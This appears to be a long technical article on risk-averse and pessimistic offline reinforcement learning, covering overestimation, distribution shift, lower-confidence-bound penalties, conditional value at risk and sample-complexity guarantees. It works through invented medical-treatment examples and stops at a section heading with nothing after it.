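# Risk-averse offline reinforcement learning: conservative objectives and what they guarantee for policies learned from fixed datasets

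## Learning decisions from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a fixed set of records of past decisions to compute a rule for making a sequence of decisions. The records list the situation someone faced, what they did and what followed. The program cannot try out decisions itself. Older papers call the same problem batch reinforcement learning.

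The method appeals most where experiments are dangerous or expensive, and medicine is the usual example. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would find it hard to let even a fully trained program direct a patient's treatment, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. Treatment histories, though, already exist. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators of human biology and psychology are hard to build, which leaves real patients as the only environment for training.

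A rule learned from records can fail in two ways. It may recommend a treatment that looks good because of a few lucky cases, or one that is good on average but ends in disaster for one patient in twenty. Researchers guard against these failures with conservative objectives, which are training goals that build in caution about thin data (pessimism) or about bad outcomes that happen by chance (risk aversion).

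### A course of treatment as a decision process

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with a serious infection. Each morning the doctor has a description of the patient's condition, called the state, s, which includes temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. The doctor then chooses a treatment, called the action, a. By the next morning the patient is in a new state, s′, which depends partly on chance. Each step has a numerical reward, r. In the simplest scheme, r is 1 when the patient goes home well and 0 at every other step.

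Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. That is a strong assumption about sick people, and Levine and colleagues suggest that a version in which the doctor sees only part of the true state may suit medicine better.

A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. Here it amounts to the habits of the hospital's doctors, which nobody may ever have written down. The return is the total reward over one patient's course, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

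return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The ordinary goal is the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods look for it by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one available, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

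Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over possible next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next state. Q-learning, the best-known method in this family, starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces the left side with an estimate of the right side. In each state, the finished policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

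A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Treatment lasts two days, there is no discounting, and the reward is 1 for recovery. On the second day 90% of stable patients recover, and so do 50% of those who are still severely ill and stay on the standard drug. Given on the first day, the standard drug stabilises 60% of patients, and a milder drug stabilises 40%. The first-day Q-values are then

- standard drug: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
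- milder drug: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

and the standard drug is the right choice. The calculation for the first day used the second-day values as inputs. Building estimates on other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. It makes the method efficient, and it also causes a good deal of the trouble described below.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The true Q-values are unknown and must be estimated from the records, and every estimate contains some error. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favours actions whose values are overestimated.

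The effect is general and was known before this field used it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

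van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a version for Q-learning. Suppose a state offers m actions, all with the same true value V. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average across the actions, but with a mean squared error of C. Then the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. That is a lower limit, and typical cases are worse. With errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which comes to a third for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

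Records of habitual practice make the problem worse, because the errors are largest for whatever the doctors seldom did. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The first action earns a reward of 1 in 99% of trials and has 10,000 records. Each of the others earns a reward of 1 in only 1% of trials and has a single record. Among these 999 poor actions, at least one will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial, giving it an average of 1. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in its 10,000 trials, so its average will be lower. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore nearly always choose one of the poor ones.

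Buckman and colleagues also proved that the loss from choosing by estimates is bounded by the sum of two terms. The first is small as long as at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate among all the options, so a single badly overestimated option can be enough to cause a large loss. They argue that real problems tend to look like their extreme case, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and no dataset is informative about most of them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes the same problem as a spurious correlation between the choice and the estimation error, and adds that it gets worse over several steps because it is harder to record every action in every state often enough.

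### How one bad estimate spreads

Go back to the infected patient. Suppose that two severely ill patients received a rescue drug on the second day, and both recovered. The drug's true success rate is 40%, so this was luck, though hardly a miracle (it happens 16% of the time). The estimate for the rescue drug is now 1.0, and the maximum in the Bellman equation puts that figure in place of the 0.5 for staying on the standard drug. The first-day values become

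- standard drug: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94
- milder drug: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.96

The ranking has flipped, and the learner now ranks the milder drug higher on the first day because it leaves more patients severely ill, a state the learner estimates is always cured. Even thousands of records for both first-day drugs would not correct this, because the error comes from the second-day estimate. The learned policy has an estimated recovery rate of 96%, but its true rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60%, compared with 74% under the original policy.

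Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give an inequality for how errors spread. After each round of updates, the total error at a state and action is at most the new error made in that round plus γ times the largest expected error inherited from the next state. If every round adds an error of 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the limit on the total is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, a hundred times the error added in a single round.

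The underlying problem is called distribution shift. The learner fits its estimates to one pattern of states and actions, then relies on them under another. Levine and colleagues separate the effects of this shift in training from its effects in use. During training, all the states come from the records, so only the action a′ inside the maximum can be unfamiliar. An action is out-of-distribution if it rarely or never appears in the records for a given state. The estimate for such an action is close to a guess, and the maximisation tends to select guesses that are too high.

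A policy in use can also encounter unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation learning, where the records label the correct action in every recorded state. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, because one early mistake can lead to states the records never covered, where the learner makes more mistakes. If the learner could collect new labels in the states it reaches, the number would grow as Hε. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, H²ε is 25 and Hε is 0.5.

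More data of the same kind does not always help. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The estimated values were enormous but the actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not close the gap.

### What trial and error would have corrected

A learner that could act would try the rescue drug on the next severely ill patients, see more than half of them fail to recover, and lower its estimate. Overestimates can even be useful in that setting, because they send the learner to collect data where its knowledge is poor (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*). A learner with a fixed dataset gets no new records to correct the overestimate.

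Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two copies of one algorithm side by side on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One copy controlled the robot, while the other learned from the same data without acting and did much worse in every trial. In another test, they supplied a million steps of expert control, and the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, which it wrongly estimated to be better than the expert's.

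Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the paired experiment on 57 Atari video games. The passive learner again performed worse than the active learner, but it strongly overestimated values in only about 12 of the games. They then had the passive learner bootstrap from the active learner's value estimates. This removed the overestimation, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it, and they attribute the failure mainly to neural networks extrapolating wrongly to actions that the data barely cover.

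This does not contradict Buckman and colleagues, whose 1,000-action example involves no neural network. Small counts alone can mislead a learner that keeps plain averages. A network adds errors of its own, and Ostrovski and colleagues argue that some of these can persist even with unlimited data from the same source. Both groups trace the problem to what is missing from the records. Consistent with this, the passive learner caught up somewhat when the active one acted more randomly and so recorded a wider range of actions.

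Remedies for overestimation that were designed for learning by trial work poorly on fixed data. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to select the best action and the other to value it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the common neural version removes only part of the bias, even with fresh data. On fixed data, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), such remedies reduce overestimation only slightly. This is unsurprising, since a second estimate drawn from the same records adds no information about a drug that two patients received. Researchers were still designing methods to address the problem in 2026. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proposes updating the estimates only through actions whose values are less uncertain.

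### Thin data and bad luck

Everything so far concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as records accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome itself. A drug that causes a fatal reaction in 5% of patients will still do so however many records the hospital keeps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, observe that the great majority of work on offline learning considers only the expected return and so ignores aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes traditional methods for often conflating the two kinds of uncertainty.

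A single decision among three treatments is enough to separate them. Outcomes lie between 0, the worst possible, and 1, the best.

- Treatment A has 1,000 records, all with outcome 0.70.
- Treatment B has 10 records, all with outcome 0.80.
- Treatment C has 1,000 records, of which 95% have outcome 0.80 and 5% have outcome 0.

The table scores them under four rules, with the winner under each rule in bold.

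| Treatment | Average | Lower bound on the average | Average of the worst tenth | Lower bound on the worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.655 | 0.70 | **0.38** |
| B | **0.80** | 0.348 | **0.80** | 0 |
| C | 0.76 | **0.715** | 0.40 | 0.04 |

By the plain average, B wins on the strength of ten patients.

The lower bound on the average is a simple form of pessimism. It subtracts a penalty of √(log(60)/(2n)) from the average of a treatment with n records. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent outcomes is likely to be from the true mean. The 60 is 3/0.05, because a 5% risk of error is split equally among the three treatments. The penalty is 0.045 for 1,000 records and 0.452 for ten, so C has the highest lower bound, and B loses only because it has so few records. If B's average stayed at 0.80, B would overtake C's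 present score at 282 records.

C, however, produces the worst possible outcome in one patient out of twenty, which its average obscures. Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, makes this visible. C's worst hundred records are fifty at 0 and fifty at 0.80, which average 0.40. B scores higher on this measure too, but on even less evidence than before, because the worst tenth of its ten records is one patient. A treatment that produced the worst outcome as often as C does would show none in ten patients about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the records give no good reason to think B is any safer than C.

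The problem comes from treating the recorded outcomes as reliable. In their own one-step example, Rigter and colleagues average the worst tenth of the outcomes predicted by several neural networks trained on the same data. The networks' predictions differ more where data are sparse, which widens the spread of predicted outcomes there, so this average penalises unfamiliar actions as well as risky ones.

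The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a direct bound on the tail for the three treatments. It puts a margin of error around the whole distribution of outcomes, and *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses it to bound conditional value at risk. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) traces bounds of this type to work by Thomas and Learned-Miller in 2019. The one-sided margin is the same √(log(60)/(2n)) as before, but here it is a share of patients. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the worst case that such a margin allows, in which that share of all outcomes, taken from the best ones, moves to the lowest possible value.

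For A, this means that 4.5% of patients might have had outcome 0. They would make up nearly half of the worst tenth, and the rest of that tenth would stay at 0.70, for an average of about 0.38. For C, the possible 4.5% is added to the recorded 5%, so almost all of the worst tenth would be at 0. For B, the margin is 45% of patients, far more than a tenth, so the bound is 0. A therefore has the highest bound, and it is the only one of the three treatments with both plenty of records and no recorded disasters.

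Pessimism about the average ruled out B but not C, and aversion to bad outcomes ruled out C but not B, so neither kind of caution can replace the other. Whether A is the right choice depends on what the hospital wants. A's average outcome is 0.06 lower than C's, so a hospital that cared only about averages should prefer C.

The combined rule also needs a lot of data. B would need 205 records before its tail bound rose above 0. After 1,000 records, A's bound on the average is 0.045 below its recorded average, but bringing its tail bound equally close to its recorded tail average would take 49,000. This is because an error concentrated in the worst tenth of patients changes the tail average ten times as much as it changes the average over all patients. The penalty shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so removing a tenfold larger error can take up to a hundred times as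 much data.

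## Pessimism about thin data and what it guarantees

A lower bound on the average was enough to rule out the treatment with only ten records. Most theory of pessimism extends that idea, first to any number of actions and then to long courses of treatment. The theory covers only average returns, not the risk of rare disasters.

### The rule for a single decision

For each action a, let r(a) be its true average reward, r̂(a) its recorded average and n(a) its number of records. The lower-confidence-bound rule chooses the action with the highest r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) is a penalty that shrinks as n(a) grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, a common choice is

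b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2n(a)))

where A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted risk of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, every recorded average is then within its penalty of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that this holds, and write a* for the best action and â for the one the rule chooses. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*)
= [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)
≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)
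≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The third line holds because â has the highest lower bound. The loss, r(a*) − r(â), is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, whatever the penalties on the other actions. For the rule that picks the highest average, the same argument gives a bound of b(a*) + b(â), where â may be the action with the fewest records.

In the 1,000-action example of Buckman and colleagues, with δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.023 for the good action, which has 10,000 records, and 2.30 for a poor action with a single record. A poor action that succeeded on its only trial scores 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, while the good action scores about 0.97. The loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.046.

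If the best action has few records, the bound 2b(a*) is too large to be useful. But the argument works with any other action a in place of a*, so the loss is also at most r(a*) − r(a) + 2b(a). The rule therefore does nearly as well as the best well-recorded action.

Choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even when nearly all the records are of the best action. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a case where the best action always earns 0.5 and the others earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so one lucky record can again mislead the learner. They proved that for any dataset size of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data distribution, yet the highest-average rule has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

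Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a smaller example. Two actions have true averages of 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Of the N records, only one is of the second action. They show that the expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N. For large N it is close to 0.16, the chance that the lone record exceeds 1.

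### Pessimistic value iteration

For a course of treatment lasting H days, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* combines the same penalty with the Bellman equation. The method, pessimistic value iteration, starts on the last day and works backwards:

1. For each state and action on that day, use the records to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. After the last day, the value is 0.
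2. Subtract a penalty b(s, a) that is larger where records are fewer. If the result is negative, replace it with 0. This is the pessimistic Q-value, Q̂(s, a).
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂(s, a), and make that number the state's value, V̂(s).
4. Go back one day and repeat, using the new values.

With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the error of the estimate in step 1, for every state, action and day at once.

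In the infected-patient example, suppose a rescue drug cured both patients who received it but has a true success rate of 40%. The example has five state-action pairs: two drugs on the first day, one treatment for stable patients on the second, and two for severely ill patients. Suppose also that every pair except the rescue drug has 1,000 records, from different patients on each day, and that the recorded rates equal the true ones. At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.051 for 1,000 records and 1.15 for two.

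The rescue drug's pessimistic value is therefore 0. Staying on the standard drug has a value of 0.449 for the severely ill, and stable patients have a value of 0.849. The first-day values are

- standard drug: 0.6 × 0.849 + 0.4 × 0.449 − 0.051 = 0.637
- milder drug: 0.4 × 0.849 + 0.6 × 0.449 − 0.051 = 0.557

The standard drug correctly ranks first again, although its estimate of 0.637 is well below the true 0.74. The rescue drug would have needed nine successes in nine patients to overtake it on the second day, and a drug that works 40% of the time has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing that.

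### Why only the good policy's path counts

The guarantee follows from splitting the loss into three terms. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the learned one. For each state s and action a, let ι(s, a) be the value step 1 would have given with the true probabilities and the same V̂, minus Q̂(s, a). A positive ι means the estimate is too low.

The loss is the best policy's true value minus the learned policy's true value. Insert the estimate V̂ between them:

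loss = (true value of π* − V̂) + (V̂ − true value of π̂)

In the second bracket, the gap on any day is −ι plus the expected gap on the next day. Following it to the end of treatment gives minus the sum of the ι's along the learned policy's path. In the first bracket, the gap on any day is +ι at the best policy's action, plus the difference between the Q̂ of that action and the Q̂ of the learned policy's action, plus the expected gap on the next day. So

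loss = − Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[Q̂(s, π*(s)) − Q̂(s, π̂(s))]

where the sums run over the H days, and the subscript on E shows whose path to follow.

This identity holds for any estimates, including the unpenalised ones that went wrong earlier. The policy learned from those estimates gave the milder drug, which left 60% of patients severely ill, and then the rescue drug, whose estimated value was 0.6 too high. The first term is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second is 0 because the estimates along the best policy's path had no errors. The third is −0.02 for the first day and 0.4 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.20 for the second. The total is 0.14, the difference between the true recovery rates of 74% and 60%.

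The first term does the damage, because the policy heads for whatever the records overrate. With a valid penalty this cannot happen. The estimate before the penalty is within b of the truth, and the method then subtracts b, so ι must lie between 0 and 2b. (Raising negative values to 0 does no harm, since true values are never negative here.) Each term now has a simple bound:

- The first is at most 0, because ι is never negative.
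- The second is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.
- The third is at most 0, because the learned policy always takes the action with the highest Q̂.

The result is the central inequality:

loss ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[b(s, a)]

In the example this is 2 × (0.051 + 0.051) = 0.21. The actual loss was 0, so the guarantee can be quite loose.

The bound does not depend on the two records of the rescue drug, because the best policy never uses it. Thin data about a bad action can only make its estimate too low, which does no harm because nobody should take that action. The learner gets this benefit without knowing which path is good. The learner can also outperform the doctors who produced the records. If they often gave a poor treatment, their average result is worse, but the extra records of that treatment do not increase the bound.

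The theorem makes no assumption about how well the records cover the possible states and actions. Doctors may have chosen treatments in any way, even changing their habits over time, as long as each outcome depended only on the recorded state and action. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* also gives a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. In these hard problems, the first action leads to either a permanently good or a permanently bad state, and the available actions differ slightly in their probability of reaching the good one.

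### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

The inequality becomes a sample size once there is a measure of how many records lie on the good path. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the coefficient

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all states and actions

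C* is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the records come from the best policy. For a single decision, it is one divided by the best action's share of the records, so if doctors give the best treatment to a quarter of their patients, C* is 4.

Suppose doctors gave each of the two drugs to half of the infected patients on the first day, and gave the rescue drug to one in a hundred of the severely ill. First-day decisions are half of all decisions. The best policy always gives the standard drug on the first day, so that state-action pair makes up 0.5 of decisions under the best policy and 0.25 in the data, a ratio of 2. The second-day ratios are lower, so C* is 2.

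Older theory required the same ratio to be bounded for every policy the learner might choose. One such policy gives the milder drug and then the rescue drug. The rescue drug would make up 0.3 of this policy's decisions but makes up 0.0025 of the data, a ratio of 120. If the doctors had never tried the rescue drug, this ratio would be infinite, but C* would still be 2.

Even ideal data can fail to cover all policies well. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two treatments over 20 days there are 2²⁰ sequences. At least one of them must make up no more than 1/2²⁰ of the data, so the worst ratio is at least 1,048,576. C* could still be small if the records favoured the right sequence.

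The algorithm does not require C* as an input, and its performance adapts to the actual value of C*. The hospital cannot look up C*, because it depends on the best policy, which the hospital is trying to find.

### How many records are enough

For a single decision, the best action appears in N/C* of the N records on average, and very probably in at least half that many. Substituting N/(2C*) for that action's count in the penalty gives the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues. If N is at least 8C* log(1/δ), the loss is at most 2√(C* log(2A/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

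With ten treatments and C* = 4, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 10,700 records. If doctors gave the best treatment to only one patient in 40, it would take about 107,000. The number of treatments matters much less, since doubling it adds only about 10% to the records needed.

Rashidinejad and colleagues found that no method can improve on the rate √(C*/N) by more than a logarithmic factor when C* is 2 or more. When C* is below 2, the cruder method of copying whatever doctors did most often is much better, because the best action makes up more than half of the data distribution. If doctors chose the best treatment 80% of the time, this copying rule has an expected loss below 0.00002 with 50 records. The rule fails completely once C* exceeds 2, and no single setting of the pessimistic penalty achieves the best rate both above and below 2.

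This flaw goes away when patients differ. With at least two kinds of patient and one decision for each, the pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithmic factors. This is because a C* near 1 no longer guarantees that the best action is the most common one for every kind of patient. If C* is 1.25, a fifth of the records can be of wrong actions, and all of them can fall on one small group of patients, where they outnumber the right ones. With S kinds of patient, the rate is √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, so with near-expert records the loss falls roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

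For long courses of decisions with discount factor γ, the 2021 analysis needed on the order of S·C*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records to bring the loss down to ε, where S is now the number of states. Chen and colleagues present the sharper result that Li and colleagues published in 2024. The order is

S·C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in general. The result holds for every target ε, however coarse, with no minimum dataset size needed before it takes effect.

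In a problem with 1,000 states, ten actions, C* = 4, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. For a target loss of 1, the formula gives 4 million samples, against 400 million for the older one. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparison. A full table of transition probabilities would have 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 entries, or 10 million, so the learner can find a good policy without enough data to estimate the whole table.

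Part of the saving comes from a better penalty. Hoeffding's inequality uses the full range of possible next-state values, here 0 to 10, while Bernstein's uses their variance. If an action has 1,000 records and the next-state values have a standard deviation of 1, the Hoeffding penalty is about 10/√1,000 = 0.32 and the Bernstein penalty is about 1/√1,000 + 10/1,000 = 0.04, again without constants. The rest of the saving comes from using every record at every iteration. Rashidinejad and colleagues had used fresh records for each iteration to keep the estimates independent, which made the proof easier but wasted data.

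C* can also exaggerate the difficulty. If the data cover all 10,000 state-action pairs evenly and the best policy spends nearly all its time in one of them, C* is close to 10,000. The clipped version caps d*(s, a) at 1/S, which lowers the coefficient to 10. Chen and colleagues report that many of the bounds still hold with this smaller number. Here S times the clipped coefficient is 10,000, so the required sample size is of the same order as for a learner that can query a simulator at will.

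### When there are too many states to count

No two patients have exactly the same laboratory results, so counting records per state soon becomes impractical. The learner instead has to assume that similar cases have similar values.

The best-understood assumption is linearity. Each state and action has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty becomes a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, plus the identity matrix. If each pair has a feature of its own, this square root equals 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the records. In general, it is larger when the records determine the prediction at φ less precisely. When the records cover the best policy's path well, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* gives a loss of order d^(3/2)·H²/√K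 for K recorded courses of treatment, up to logarithms, regardless of the number of states.

The meaning of coverage changes too. Jiang and Xie explain that the data need only cover the feature directions that a policy uses, and that estimating the policy's value requires covering only its average feature vector. For example, a drug dose x might have features (1, x). Half the patients in the records received a dose of 1 and half a dose of 3, and the best dose is 2. Nobody received that dose, so the ratio behind C* is infinite, but the linear coefficient φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data, is 1. For a dose of 6 it would be 17, because the learner has to extrapolate. This all depends on the response being linear in the dose. If a dose of 2 is toxic, these records contain no sign of it, and the penalty will not reflect it.

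For general classes of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, it is not even enough for the class to contain the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a standard method of repeated fitting diverges with such a class and unlimited data. The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This assumption is awkward because enlarging a class can make it false.

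Pessimism needs a different form here, because C for a given policy depends on unknown transition probabilities and so cannot go straight into a penalty. The version that Jiang and Xie describe keeps every function in the class that satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data to within a small error. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and then picks the policy with the highest score. The loss relative to any chosen comparison policy is at most of order

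(V_max/(1 − γ)) × √(C_π log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

where V_max is the highest possible return, n is the number of records, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and C_π is the coverage of the comparison policy alone. Without pessimism, the largest C_π over all policies takes its place. Pessimism also weakens the completeness assumption, which now has to hold only for the comparison policy. For every other policy, the class need only contain its true Q-function.

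Searching over all policies in this way is impractical. A variant that needs less computation adjusts one policy step by step against its own worst-case function, but each step still requires solving a hard optimisation problem when the functions are neural networks. Chen and colleagues restrict their monograph to problems with finitely many states and actions, and observe that complete and sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings.

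### Is pessimism optimal?

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenged the view, encouraged by the matching lower bounds, that pessimism is the best possible approach to fixed data. The paper studied a single decision among k actions and compared rules that choose the action with the highest r̂(a) + c/√n(a). A negative c makes the rule pessimistic, zero picks the action with the highest average, and a positive c makes the rule optimistic, favouring actions with few records.

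They fixed the number of records for each action and considered the largest expected loss over reward distributions of a standard type. No rule can guarantee a loss of smaller order than 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count. Every rule with c between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and +√(2 log(k/δ)), for a suitable δ, comes within a logarithmic factor of that bound. By this standard, pessimism, optimism and plain averages are equally good up to that factor.

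An invented case shows why. An old drug cures 50% of patients and has 1,000 records. A new drug has four records, and its true cure rate is either 80% or 20%. With Hoeffding penalties at δ = 0.05, the pessimistic rule virtually always chooses the old drug and the optimistic rule virtually always chooses the new one, whatever happened to the four patients. The expected losses are

| True cure rate of the new drug | Pessimistic | Highest average | Optimistic |
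|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Pessimism and optimism have the same worst case, and here the plain average does better than both. But suppose there are 100 new drugs, each tested on four patients and each with a true cure rate of 20%. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of them cured three or more of its four patients, in which case the plain average picks a bad drug, while the pessimistic rule still picks the old one.

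Xiao and colleagues derived separate bounds that show when each rule does well. Number the actions from best to worst, let Δᵢ be how much worse action i is than the best, and let wᵢ = √(8 log(k/δ)/nᵢ). Apart from a small added δ, the expected loss is at most the smallest value, over all i, of

- Δᵢ + wᵢ for the pessimistic rule
- Δᵢ + the largest wⱼ among actions worse than i, for the optimistic rule
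- Δᵢ + half of wᵢ + half of the largest wⱼ among actions worse than i, for the highest average.

To choose well, a pessimistic rule needs plenty of records for at least one good action. An optimistic rule needs plenty of records for every action worse than some good one, so that any action that still looks uncertain is probably good. Picking the action with the highest average works well only when both conditions hold.

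In simulations with 100 actions, the optimistic rule did better when the data contained very few records of the best action, or of the ten best, and the remaining records were spread evenly over the other actions. The pessimistic rule did better when the best or tenth-best action had most of the records. The conditions that favor the optimistic rule are less likely to arise by chance. If a random half of ten actions has unlimited records and the other half has one each, the pessimistic rule's bound is lower than the optimistic rule's at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, the guarantee is only 50%. Doctors do not choose at random, however, and a hospital that had just acquired a better drug would have few records of it, which favors the optimistic rule.

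Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule for learning from fixed data can do about as well on each problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem, although such rules exist for learning by trial and error. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, one where the first action is better and one where the second is. A rule with a slight bias towards the first action still has a near-optimal worst case, yet it errs exponentially less often on the first problem than an unbiased rule does. A rule biased the other way has the same advantage on the second problem. No single rule can match each biased rule on the problem it favours, and the shortfall grows without limit as the number of records increases.

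They then proposed a criterion that does separate the rules. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, even for someone who knows which action is best. A large loss therefore counts for less when the best action has few records, because its value is hard to estimate. Under this criterion, the pessimistic rule's worst ratio is at most of order √(log n), where n is the total number of records. The worst ratios for the optimistic rule and the rule that picks the highest average can exceed that order by any factor.

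This is consistent with the results based on C*, which restrict the set of problems instead of reweighting them. In the table, C* is 251 if the new drug, which has 4 of the 1,004 records, is better, and 1.004 if the old one is. Limiting C* to 10 would exclude the first row, which is the only case where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues keep both rows because they fix the counts and let any action be the best. The lower bound in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* is closer to their weighted criterion because it also measures loss relative to the uncertainty along the best path.

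The case for pessimism depends on the belief that the people whose decisions were recorded often chose something close to the best action. That is plausible for experienced doctors using established drugs, but it cannot be confirmed from the records alone. The case also depends on judging a policy by the return it guarantees. A hospital might instead care about regret, the difference between its return and the best it could have achieved. Jiang and Xie give an example in which two actions have the same worst-case regret and choosing between them at random halves it. If the new drug had no records at all, always choosing the same drug would risk a regret of 0.30, while tossing a coin for each patient would risk an average regret of 0.15.

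## Conservative objectives for neural networks

The penalties described so far shrink as the count of records grows, but counts are uninformative when measurements are continuous. A patient's exact combination of temperature, blood pressure and forty laboratory results appears only once, with one action, so every recorded state-action pair has a count of 1 and every other pair has a count of 0.

A neural network can still estimate Q-values, because training it on one patient also changes its estimates for similar patients. But it also outputs a Q-value for a drug that nobody in that condition received, with no indication of how reliable that value is. The linear penalty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) does not apply exactly either, because a network's features change as it trains. Practical algorithms therefore use rough substitutes for the missing count. They keep the policy near recorded actions, lower the Q-values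 of unrecorded ones, take the smallest of several estimates, or penalise disagreement between learned models.

Most of these algorithms train a critic network, which estimates Q-values, and a policy network, which outputs the action. The policy network is needed because a continuous scale has too many possible doses to try each one. Researchers usually test these algorithms on D4RL, a 2020 collection of datasets mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The "random" datasets come from random actions, "medium" ones from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" ones from everything that policy did while training, and "medium-expert" ones from a mixture of medium and expert runs.

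### Staying near recorded actions

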